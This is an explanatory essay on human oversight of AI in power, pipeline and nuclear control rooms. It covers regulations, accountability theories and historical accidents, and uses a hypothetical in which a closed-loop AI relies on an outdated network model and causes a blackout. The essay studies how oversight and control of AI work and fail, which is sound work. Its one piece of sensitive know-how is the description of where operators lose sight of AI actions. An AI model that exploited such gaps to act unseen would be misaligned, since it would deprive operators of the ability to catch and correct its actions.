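# Human oversight of AI in infrastructure control rooms: accountability without an equal real-time view

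## How a control room works and what is delegated to AI

Human oversight of AI in infrastructure control rooms aims to keep people in charge of, and accountable for, the AI systems that help run power grids, water networks, railways and similar services. Both the operator and the infrastructure company are accountable. The operator on shift monitors the infrastructure and can act on it, while the company runs it and has the legal duty to do so safely. AI now advises operators, and in some places it controls equipment directly. It can process far more measurements than a person can and respond within seconds, but the operator and the company are still responsible.

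Power grids are the clearest example, partly because supply has to match demand at every moment. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the Texas electric load, has roughly 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers on its grid, according to its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

### From a sensor to a switch

Engineers call the equipment in this chain operational technology, or OT. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT in its 2023 security guide as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a correction, and an actuator, such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker, makes the change. Some loops repeat within milliseconds and others take minutes.

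A grid is too spread out to run in person, so operators use a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. It collects measurements from remote sites, displays the data in one place and sends commands back to them.

In a hypothetical example, a power line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts. A distant power station fails, the current redistributes over the remaining paths, and the line now carries 1,080 megawatts. Over several minutes, the metal heats up, making the line sag towards the trees below.

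Sensors at the substation register the higher current, and a small field computer, the remote terminal unit, stores the reading. The control server polls that unit over fibre, telephone line, radio or satellite. NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as example polling intervals. With a 60-second interval, the figure on the operator's screen can be up to a minute old, although field sites can send urgent alarms without waiting to be polled.

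In the control room, software checks the reading against the line's limit and raises an alarm. Two other programs are usually important on a transmission grid. A state estimator fits the readings to a mathematical model of the network to work out its most likely condition, even when some readings are missing or faulty. Contingency analysis then simulates losing important lines and generators one at a time and lists the losses that would overload other equipment. The operator sees the results as diagrams, colours and lists, and the overload may not stand out among them. Kroposki (2025), who directs a power systems centre at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, notes that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms.

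Now somebody has to choose a remedy. The operator can have one power station produce less and another more, or open and close breakers so that the current takes different paths, or, as a last resort, disconnect customers. Suppose that every megawatt shifted from station A to station B takes 0.3 megawatts off the line. Clearing the excess of 80 then means shifting 80 ÷ 0.3, or about 267 megawatts, and that shift may overload a different line. So the operator simulates the remedy first. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe this work as largely manual. Engineers facing a congested line have live data, forecasts and simulators, but little automated help in finding candidate remedies, and they explore the possibilities from experience. (The group includes staff of the French and Dutch transmission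 companies, so this is close to a first-hand account.)

Once the operator decides, SCADA sends the command back to the substation, and the breaker opens or closes. The next round of polling shows whether the flow has dropped.

### Old automation and learned systems

Machines acted on the grid without human approval long before the current wave of AI. A protective relay, for example, measures current at the substation and opens a breaker when the reading crosses a preset threshold. If our sagging line touches a tree, the relay disconnects it in a fraction of a second. NIST notes that most devices of this kind have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control centre, because some control tasks require a speed and regularity that people cannot reliably provide.

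A relay is easy to oversee because it follows a rule that an engineer chose. Another engineer can read the rule, test it in advance and check afterwards whether the device followed it. The relay can still be wrong, for instance if someone set the threshold badly, but engineers can find out why using ordinary methods.

Developers do not write such a rule into a machine-learning system. They train it on past or simulated data until its outputs are good enough, and the relationship between measurements and outputs is spread over many numerical weights. ERCOT acknowledges that the complexity of these models makes it hard to see how they reach a decision, and that power engineers hesitate to trust them where reliability is crucial.

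Large language models (LLMs) produce text in response to text. Developers usually build some randomness into them, so the same question can get different answers, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. An AI agent is software that uses AI models to process data, make decisions and start actions by itself, rather than only producing an answer.

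According to CISA's guidance, predictive machine-learning models typically run close to the equipment, in local controllers, SCADA systems and site-wide supervision. LLMs are mostly used in the business network, often on data exported from the control system. CISA writes that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

It is less clear how long that advice will hold. ERCOT's complaints about LLMs in August 2025 included a shortage of power-engineering training data and poor adaptation to physical principles. Stronger models may have reduced both problems. But a more capable model can still produce variable outputs and rely on reasoning that nobody can inspect.

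Energy companies have used some form of AI for decades, according to Kroposki, beginning with expert systems that encoded specialists' rules. The important change for oversight is the move from rules that people wrote to behaviour that a system learned, especially when the system's output goes straight to a switch.

### Advising and acting

In advisory operation, the AI recommends, and a person decides and carries out the action. In closed-loop operation, the AI's decision goes to the equipment without a person approving it first. The term "closed-loop" can mislead engineers, who use it for any arrangement in which the output feeds back to correct the input, including one where an operator reads a screen and adjusts a generator.

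CISA makes nearly the same distinction between passive and active AI. A company can feed a passive system's recommendations into its existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies warn that with an active system, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they advise companies to limit active control without a human in the loop.

That phrase belongs to a family. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, set out four versions for critical infrastructure, and the overloaded line shows how they differ:

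- **Human in the loop.** The AI proposes opening a breaker, and nothing happens until the operator approves. This covers advisory operation, and also systems that carry out the action themselves after a click.
- **Human on the loop.** The AI opens the breaker. The operator watches and can stop or override it.
- **Human out of the loop.** The system acts within preset limits and nobody routinely watches each action. A relay works this way.
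- **Human in command.** People set the goals, limits and escalation rules in advance, and the AI works inside them.

Sharma and Pursiainen place the crucial boundary between AI that needs an operator's approval to act and AI that acts unless the operator overrides it. If the operator is busy with another alarm, the first does nothing and an overloaded line stays overloaded, while the second goes ahead, rightly or wrongly.

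A single grid can use all four at once. Sharma and Pursiainen propose full automation for millisecond balancing, a supervisor with an override for steady-state operation, and human approval for restoring service or reconfiguring the network. Under their scheme, a person must approve switching to relieve our line. The proposal is based on standards and earlier literature rather than control-room trials, so it offers reasons for where to require approval but no evidence that approval works.

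### Control, oversight and "the loop"

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which laws and company policies tend to conflate. Control is operational and is meant to prevent failures before or during an event, through programmed limits, approval steps or shutdowns. For example, software might block the AI from opening two particular breakers together. Oversight either belongs to governance or comes after the event, as with audits, incident reports and liability. It is meant to detect failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to avoid a repeat. A manager's monthly review of the AI's switching log is one example.

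An operator watching a closed-loop AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. Manheim and Homewood classify this kind of live monitoring as "active oversight", and they add that oversight prevents harm only when it can trigger some form of control. They say the person must understand the system and its outputs, and be able to intervene before the harm occurs. No one can intervene in a car's fuel injection quickly enough, so engineers set its limits in advance. Both conditions depend on the ability to detect a failure, which Manheim and Homewood treat as indispensable to every kind of oversight.

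They are also sceptical of approval steps. Some systems include a person only to confirm what the software has already decided, which makes an automated process look as though it involves human judgement. Saying that there is a human in the loop is not enough; a company has to show, for each risk, that someone supervises the system in a meaningful way. In one of their examples, a human quality inspector works at the end of an automated production line. Managers can describe this arrangement as an automated process with outside oversight or as one system with a human in the loop, but the inspector does the same work either way.

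Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "in the loop". In early diagrams of remotely supervised machines, they note, information runs from sensors to a controller and instructions run back to actuators, so a person placed on that circuit is in a loop. Most of the AI decision systems now given the label take in information from many places, and the outcome does not routinely flow back to those places. Describing the reviewer of such a system as "in the loop" offers the reassurance of a control circuit without showing that the reviewer changes anything. They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. That review covers decision systems generally, so it gives a reason to test the arrangement in a control room but does not measure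 how well it performs there.

I don't think a control room entirely escapes the objection, even though it has the kind of sensor-and-actuator loop that Wilson and colleagues accept as genuine.

 

Wilson and colleagues distinguish a control loop, which carries commands, from an information loop, which keeps a person aware of what is going on. An operator who has to click "approve" before a breaker opens is in the control loop, but is mostly outside the information loop if the screen shows only the recommendation and a green tick. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify which loop is meant.

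### What AI does in control rooms now

Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 show AI being used mostly to forecast, flag and advise. In one review, ERCOT lists two current machine learning tools. One forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible consumers, and the other detects anomalies in market prices. The review describes live recommendations to operators as something the technology could provide.

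In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a survey from the US Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) found generative AI mainly in business tasks such as answering customers. But it is moving closer to operations. CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, was piloting an assistant that reads free-form outage reports, matches them with system data and summarises the result for staff who used to sift through the reports by hand. In Europe, TenneT's GridOptions gives operators a range of remedies to weigh. Other sectors have similar systems. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a Swiss railway system that offers dispatchers routing options, and an air traffic system in which human controllers still bear ultimate responsibility for safety.

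Some AI systems take action themselves. Stewart and colleagues report that companies are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation, but cite Entergy Louisiana as a successful closed-loop case. Its system uses smart-meter data to predict transformer failures, then reconfigures the local network or sends out crews. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and saved more than 48,000 outage minutes. Those figures come from the trade press and depend on a guess about what would have happened without the system. Part of the benefit also comes from crews replacing transformers early rather than from autonomous control.

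Suppose the line overloads again, this time with an AI in closed-loop operation. The AI reads every measurement, finds a switching action that clears the overload and carries it out within seconds. The operator's screen shows one new message, "congestion relieved." But the action leaves a town dependent on a single line, because the AI's network model still lists a second line as available, although a maintenance crew took it out of service that morning. The operator knew about the crew, but her screen did not show that the AI was about to rely on that line, so she did not know. Twenty minutes later the remaining line trips and the town loses power. The regulator wants an explanation from the company, and the company wants to know why the operator did not stop the AI when she had the authority and a working stop button.

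## What operators and companies answer for, and when that is fair

After a blackout like this one, the regulator would look first at the company. Infrastructure law mostly makes the company responsible for running the system safely and for training, certifying and equipping its operators. Nuclear power is the main exception, because reactor operators hold personal licences. Duties on AI suppliers are newer, and those that cover control rooms come mostly from European law.

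### Grid rules in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In NERC's terms, a "Transmission Operator" is a company, and the person on shift is a "System Operator".

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires a company to fill each real-time position that affects reliability with someone who holds a valid certificate. At a transmission company, the certificate covers emergencies, protection equipment and voltage, among other subjects. A company that puts an uncertified person in such a position violates the standard, which classifies every violation of this kind as severe.

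Uncertified staff may still do the work if a certified operator at the same position supervises them directly. A footnote gives that operator "ultimate responsibility" for how they perform it. NERC presumably had trainees in mind, and software is not "personnel", but a company might be tempted to apply the same arrangement to AI, with a certified operator supervising the system and answering for the result. The main weakness of this analogy is that an experienced operator can ask a trainee why he wants to open a breaker and make him wait while she considers his answer, but she may not be able to do the same with an AI.

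NERC's *Transmission Operations* places the duty to act on the transmission company, which must keep its area reliable either by acting itself or by instructing others. Power stations and local distributors must obey those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The company must also ensure that real-time conditions are assessed at least every 30 minutes, and start its plan for relieving an overload once it finds one. It must keep evidence that it did all this, such as operator logs and voice recordings.

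Only two of the requirements deal with the authority of individual operators. Companies must let them approve or refuse planned outages and maintenance of measuring, control and monitoring equipment. Companies must also have duplicate data links for their main control centres and test them every 90 days. These rules protect the operator's access to measurements, but they don't cover access to the reasoning of a program that acts on those measurements.

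The blackout in our example could fall between two compliant assessments, since the town lost power only twenty minutes after the AI acted. Control rooms usually run the analysis more often than every half hour, but an analysis that used the same outdated maintenance record would have repeated the AI's mistake.

### Nuclear plants and pipelines

A US reactor operator needs an individual licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a licensed person on shift "is responsible for the duties covered by that position". The eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* ties the licence to one plant and to specified controls, and forbids the holder to transfer it. She can't lend her authority to a colleague, or presumably to a program. The Commission can suspend or revoke the licence, so she can lose the right to do her job because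 of an error.

For existing reactors, section 50.54 of the regulations gives the company a matching duty. It may let only licensed operators handle the controls, which the eCFR defines as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is speeding up or dying down). Anyone using other equipment that can affect reactivity indirectly needs the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator present at the controls.

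The requirement for both knowledge and consent is the clearest legal answer to the problem of operators approving actions they don't understand. An operator's approval does not satisfy the rule if the operator doesn't know what the action will do to the reactor.

Part 53, a newer set of rules that companies can choose for new reactors, requires less. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a licensed operator must monitor plant conditions while people use such equipment, but does not have to consent to its use. The monitoring requirement does not apply during load following, when a reactor varies its output to match grid demand. The plant must then have something that can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safety. This can be an operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with extra-cautious settings.

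Part 53 allows a machine to refuse a demand, but not to authorise a departure from the plant's licence. If protecting the public in an emergency requires such a departure, a licensed operator of the appropriate grade must approve it beforehand.

US pipeline regulations focus more on working conditions. (In the regulations, the person on shift is the "controller" and the company is the "operator".) The federal control-room rules, which are nearly identical for gas and hazardous liquids, require each company to write down what its operators may decide in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and who may overrule them. The company must provide the information and tools those roles require, and check that safety-related displays match the equipment in the field whenever it changes the displays or the equipment. It must also limit working hours to reduce fatigue. At least once a year, it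 must check that each operator's workload leaves enough time to analyse alarms and react to them.

Regulators wrote these rules with conventional SCADA systems in mind, but a pipeline company would arguably already be in breach if it told an operator to supervise an AI without giving her a way to follow its actions. The company must provide adequate information for whatever role it assigns, including supervising an AI.

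### What Europe asks of suppliers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it. In a control room, these are normally the supplier and the infrastructure company. A company that builds its own system, or substantially modifies one it bought, takes on the supplier's duties too.

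The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which takes much more than a stop button. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

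Under Article 26, the company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The operator has no duties under either article, and the Act mentions her only as someone the supplier and the company must equip.

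The Act has two gaps that matter for grids. First, it is unclear which grid systems count as "safety components". The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could include an AI that switches power lines. But the explanatory recital describes systems that protect infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. An AI that relieves congestion as part of ordinary operation is a borderline case, and its supplier has an obvious reason to argue that it is not a safety component. Second, people affected by decisions based on high-risk AI can often demand an explanation under the Act, but this right does not cover critical infrastructure, so the residents of the town that lost power could not use it.

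None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, the date moves to 2 August 2028.

| Rules | Operator | Infrastructure company | Supplier |
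|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid standards | Holds a certificate; answers for uncertified staff under her supervision | Must keep the grid reliable and staff it with certified people | No duty in these standards |
| US nuclear operating rules | Holds a personal licence; responsible for the duties of her position | Must keep unlicensed people away from the controls | No duty in these provisions |
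| US pipeline control-room rules | Carries out the role the company defines | Must provide authority, information, time and rest | No duty in these rules |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No duty under Articles 14 and 26 | Must appoint competent overseers, monitor and keep logs | Must make effective oversight possible |

### Who "humans" are in the guidance

In their December 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology, which has no legal force, CISA and its partners write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of equipment and people. They compare AI with the other tools people make to keep a plant safe, and say that people remain responsible when the tool is an AI.

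That rules out blaming the software, but it leaves open which humans are responsible. They could include an operator, a data engineer or a chief executive. The agencies partly fill this gap by advising companies to settle the roles of data owners, model developers and users in advance, to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. They also advise companies to agree responsibilities with the AI's manufacturer and with whoever installs it. In our example, someone had to make sure that the AI's network model matched the maintenance schedule. If no document assigned that task, everyone involved could truthfully say that it wasn't theirs.

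CISA also wants contracts to spell out a product's AI features and the conditions under which the customer can switch them off. Under the guidance, suppliers should tell customers if they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Companies should log the AI's decisions under an identity that no person or ordinary program shares. Otherwise, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the operator or the AI opened a breaker.

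The agencies advise limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI's response, but their guidance does not ban it. A regulator or court might still treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

NERC similarly said in its 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations that the operator should have the final input. No later NERC paper appears to have replaced it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the body that oversees reliability standards in Texas, Dziho (2026) called AI a tool and no replacement for engineers or operators, and advised that people review its recommendations.

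"Final input" makes sense in advisory operation but is harder to apply to closed-loop operation, where the operator has it only if she learns of an action while she can still stop or reverse it. Wanting her to have the final input does not ensure that she learns in time.

### When an operator deserves the blame

A company may owe a fine without any individual deserving blame, and an operator may deserve blame without having broken a regulation. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a test that helps with the individual. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

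- **Causal power.** She can make enough of a difference to the system and its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** She can know what she needs to know about the situation.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on a course of action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions.** She is trying to do what the role is for.

On the group's account, a person needs causal power, epistemic access and self-control to be morally responsible for an outcome. An effective overseer needs all three and fitting intentions as well. A saboteur at the control desk may be fully responsible for the damage he does, but he is not an effective overseer because he lacks those intentions.

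If that is right, a company can't fairly blame an operator for an AI's failure when she was unable to oversee it. Whatever would make the blame fair would also have put her in a position to prevent the harm.

Now take the operator in our example, who had a stop button and a screen that read "congestion relieved".

She had some control over the outcome, but less than the button appeared to give her. The AI finished switching within seconds, and stopping it after that would not have closed the breaker again. For the next twenty minutes, she could still have reversed the action herself or found the town a second supply, but only if she knew she needed to.

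Operators can also have less authority in practice than on paper. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists several common false assumptions about oversight, including the belief that operators have the authority to decide. People may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it was right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. The report draws its examples mostly from public services and medicine, but the fear of consequences applies easily to a grid. If managers review every unnecessary stop and never review an unnecessary approval, operators will soon learn that approving is safer for them.

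She fails the test on epistemic access, because nothing on her screen connected the AI's action with the maintenance work she knew about. One more sentence on the screen, stating that the town's backup supply now depended on the second line, would have been enough, even without a full account of how the AI reached its decision.

The company can reply that she could have opened the network diagram and seen that the town depended on a single line. Not knowing something is a poor excuse when a person could easily have found out. A doctor who never opens a patient's file, for example, can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know about the allergy.

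How far the reply succeeds depends on what the job allowed. Suppose that the AI makes four switching actions in a twelve-hour shift, and the written procedure tells the operator to check the diagram after each one. Skipping the check would then be careless, and some of the blame would be hers. Suppose instead that it makes 200 actions, and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking them all would take 1,000 minutes, and the shift has only 720. A procedure that demands it gives the company a document to point to after an accident and gives the operator nothing she can use. (Whether people notice such errors even when they have time is a separate matter, and the evidence is not encouraging.)

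Operators can more easily meet the conditions of self-control and intentions here, but a company can undermine both. Fatigue weakens self-control, which is one reason to value the pipeline rules on working hours. A bonus for reducing congestion could give an operator a reason to leave the AI running when she has doubts.

So by this test the operator was not morally responsible for the blackout, unless she neglected a check she had the time and instructions to make. She might still answer for something smaller, such as failing to report that the AI's messages gave her too little information to supervise it.

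The test's weakness is that "sufficient" power and "suitable" access are matters of degree, and the theory doesn't supply a threshold. Two reasonable investigators could agree on every fact about the screen and still disagree about whether it showed her enough. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) suggest a more practical standard, which is how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A company can at least try to measure that before an accident, for instance by inserting faults in a simulator and counting how many the operators catch. But a good average would show only that the arrangement tends to work, and an individual operator may still have had no chance of preventing harm on the night in question.

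### When nobody seems to be responsible

If the operator isn't to blame, someone else may be, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough knowledge of it and control over it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and a user who follows the manual takes on responsibility for using it properly. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm they cause.

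A better example of such a gap than our blackout would be a case where the data are correct, the tests were thorough, and the AI still takes a harmful action that no engineer can explain even afterwards. In our blackout, the AI relied on an out-of-date record, and engineers have known for decades that bad data leads to bad decisions. An investigator could find out who should have updated the record, or who connected the AI to equipment without checking that its data were current.

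Even then, Matthias's argument is less persuasive for companies than for individuals. Nobody at the company could have predicted that particular action, but its managers could predict that a learned system would sometimes do something unexpected, and they chose to connect it to the breakers anyway. That choice may have been reasonable, for example if the AI prevents far more blackouts than it causes, but the managers still made it knowing the risk.

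Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent such gaps through design. They set two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

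Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, or even to watch. A protective relay could meet both conditions. It responds to the relevant fact, the current in the line, and the engineer who set its threshold understands what it will do and knows that she answers for the setting. The account is therefore more useful for infrastructure than one limited to the person on shift, since much of what keeps a grid safe happens too fast for anyone to supervise.

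The AI in our example fails on tracking. It responded to the overload but not to the maintenance crew, and it didn't account for the towns' need for a second line as backup. Tracing is harder to judge. The engineers who approved closed-loop operation understood the AI but didn't know about that morning's work, while the operator knew about the work but not how the AI would behave. Together they knew enough to prevent the blackout, but neither knew enough alone.

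It is sensible to make somebody responsible for reconciling the AI's model with the maintenance schedule. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, others watch how the system behaves over weeks and redesign or retrain it, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. Under that division, the second group is responsible for a recurring mismatch between the model and the schedule. The operator can report the mismatch, but she can't be expected to rediscover it during a night shift.

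Tracking leaves open the difficult question of whose reasons should count. The company may want to relieve congestion cheaply, while the town wants a secure supply. An AI could follow the company's priorities perfectly and still leave residents worse off. Someone has to settle that conflict before the system goes live, and it should not be left to an operator who discovers it during a shift.

### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

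Blame for a failure often goes to whoever was closest to it, even if they had little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can come to absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

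One of her main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure. It should have closed after a few seconds but stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and no instrument directly showed the valve's position. Other readings led them to believe the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the reactor core melted.

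At Three Mile Island, the automatic system had correctly started emergency cooling, and the operators throttled it. The presidential commission that investigated found that the operators' actions turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody had passed a clear warning on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

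Under Sterz's conditions, the crew had plenty of causal power, which is why their mistake did so much damage, but they lacked epistemic access. Their situation closely resembles our operator's. The light indicated what the control system had ordered, just as "congestion relieved" indicated what the AI had achieved, but neither showed the condition that was about to matter.

Engineers could say exactly what the light at Three Mile Island meant, and could have fixed the ambiguity with a better sensor. A learned system is harder to fix because the company may not know which of the AI's assumptions the operator will need to see until one turns out to be false.

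EDPS uses a more recent case, the Boeing 737 MAX. Software on the aircraft could push the nose down automatically, and Boeing assumed that pilots would handle any unusual situation. Pilots always have the formal authority to take over, but these pilots had too little training and information about the software, and struggled to override it in an emergency. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

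Elish's cases illustrate a mechanism but don't show how often it operates, because she chose them as cautionary tales. Operators also don't always take all the blame. After Three Mile Island, regulators demanded changes in training and control-room design across the US nuclear industry. The risk of scapegoating is greatest when an investigation ends early, because "the operator failed to intervene" is usually true and easy to establish, and replacing the operator is a cheap remedy. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad oversight arrangements can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". A company that installs a stop button and little else may put its operators in that position, even if nobody there intends to make them scapegoats.

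### Why companies can answer for what they did not know

A strong objection to tying responsibility to knowledge is that companies regularly answer for harm that nobody in them foresaw, so an AI's opacity should not excuse anyone. An employer usually has to pay for damage that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the managers did nothing wrong. International nuclear conventions make the company that runs a plant liable for nuclear damage without proof of fault, and direct claims to that company instead of its suppliers. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defect even if it took all reasonable care.

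For the company, it shouldn't. The company decided to use the AI and receives the savings. It can buy insurance and spread the cost of an accident over many customers. Above all, it can do something about its own ignorance: demand better documentation from the supplier, pay for more tests, or refuse to connect a system that it doesn't understand well enough. Strict liability gives it a reason to do those things, because not knowing is no defence. (The incentive may be weaker for a regulated monopoly that can pass its costs on to customers, so regulators have to decide which costs it may recover.)

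Hardly any of this applies to the operator. She didn't choose the AI and doesn't share in the savings. She can't order a redesign, and insurance can't restore her career. Making her liable for what she could not see gives her a reason to want more information but no means of getting it. Punishing a person also means judging that she acted badly, whereas a company can be made to pay damages without that judgement. The judgement is false if she did as well as anyone could have with the information on her screen.

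The law sometimes punishes individuals without proof that they knew of a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. But the Court based his guilt on the authority his position gave him to prevent or correct the problem, and it allowed a defendant to argue that he had been powerless to do so. In a control room, that reasoning applies much more to the executive who approved closed-loop operation than to the operator on the night shift.

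Operators who face no personal consequences may stop paying attention, but excusing an operator for what she couldn't see doesn't mean excusing her for everything. EU rules on reporting incidents in civil aviation, which also cover air traffic controllers, take a workable middle position called a "just culture". Front-line staff should not be punished for decisions that match their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. The purpose is partly practical, because people who expect punishment for honest mistakes stop reporting them, and the organisation loses its best source of information about what is going wrong.

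The rules don't override national criminal law, and investigators will find it hard to tell an honest mistake from gross negligence. Still, the rules would distinguish between two operators whom a simple rule of "the human is responsible" treats alike. One reads "congestion relieved", has no reason to doubt it and moves on to the next alarm. The other reads a warning that the town now depends on a line she knows is out of service, and dismisses it to clear her screen.

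## Why the AI can have the more complete real-time view

The operator in our example and the AI relied on the same sensors, but the AI had every measurement on the grid, while her screen read "congestion relieved". Much of the detail she didn't see had been left out deliberately, because no person could work with the raw data.

### From the sensor to the operator's attention

Control centres poll their field equipment only at intervals, so some detail never reaches the control room. If a voltage dips and recovers between two readings, neither shows the dip. Faster sensors capture some of this detail, but mostly for software to analyse. After 2003, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory led an effort to install more precise instruments across the grid. The instruments produced so much data that the laboratory's researchers used machine learning to study it, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes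 Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

The state estimator runs next and needs data on which lines and breakers are in service. If that data is wrong, the estimator may produce no solution, or one with a large error.

Slow sampling and a bad estimate can mislead the AI as well as the operator. The losses after that point mostly affect the operator.

Alarm software reports changes in equipment status and breaches of preset limits. The sample message in Kelly's *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3 Control Room of the Future* (2024), a report for Australia's national science agency, gives a line's name, the word "overload", and a load of 105 against a limit of 100. A line whose load climbs from 60 to 99 in ten minutes would not trigger that alarm. Twenty neighbouring lines all at 90 would not trigger it either, although together they may leave the grid with little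 room for another failure.

The data that reaches a control room still has to fit on its displays. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French transmission company RTE, describes control rooms where operators try to "supervise everything" on dozens of screens. A fact can be in the system and still take several steps to find. The official report on the 2003 North American blackout, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, describes alarms at MISO, which coordinated the grid across much of the US Midwest, that identified a breaker but not the line it belonged to. Operators had to look up the line separately, and they missed the important alarms.

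Finally, the operator has to be paying attention, and she may be on the phone or busy with another fault. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, point out that operators in highly automated plants may spend a long time only monitoring before an alarm suddenly makes them essential.

An AI connected to the data feed can take in the readings, or the state estimator's results, as fast as they arrive, without needing an alarm, a screen or a spare moment. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory has trained models directly on voltages, power and frequency. He complains that operators analyse only a few of the grid's possible futures, which can run into the billions.

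Whether an AI has the more complete view depends partly on where in the chain the company connects it. Kelly's team also built a prototype in which a language model answers questions about alarm messages. Such a system receives only what the alarm software lets through, so it would have no record of the line that climbed to 99.

### 75,000 readings a minute

Suppose a control centre receives 5,000 measurements, each refreshed every 4 seconds. That makes 75,000 readings a minute (5,000 × 15), or 750,000 in ten minutes.

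Published alarm guidance gives a rough idea of how much of this a person can handle. The two best-known guides are EEMUA 191, from a British-based association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on both, sets a target of about one alarm per operator console every ten minutes in steady conditions. It rates two as sub-optimal and more than ten as a flood. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover before taking on the next one.

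EEMUA's own guidance has been slightly more generous, counting one to two alarms in ten minutes as "manageable", according to *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005). All these figures predate the fourth edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), and they come from process plants, so a grid company would have to adapt them. But at the target rate, our operator gets 72 alarms in a twelve-hour shift while the AI gets 54 million readings, so even a large adjustment would leave a huge gap.

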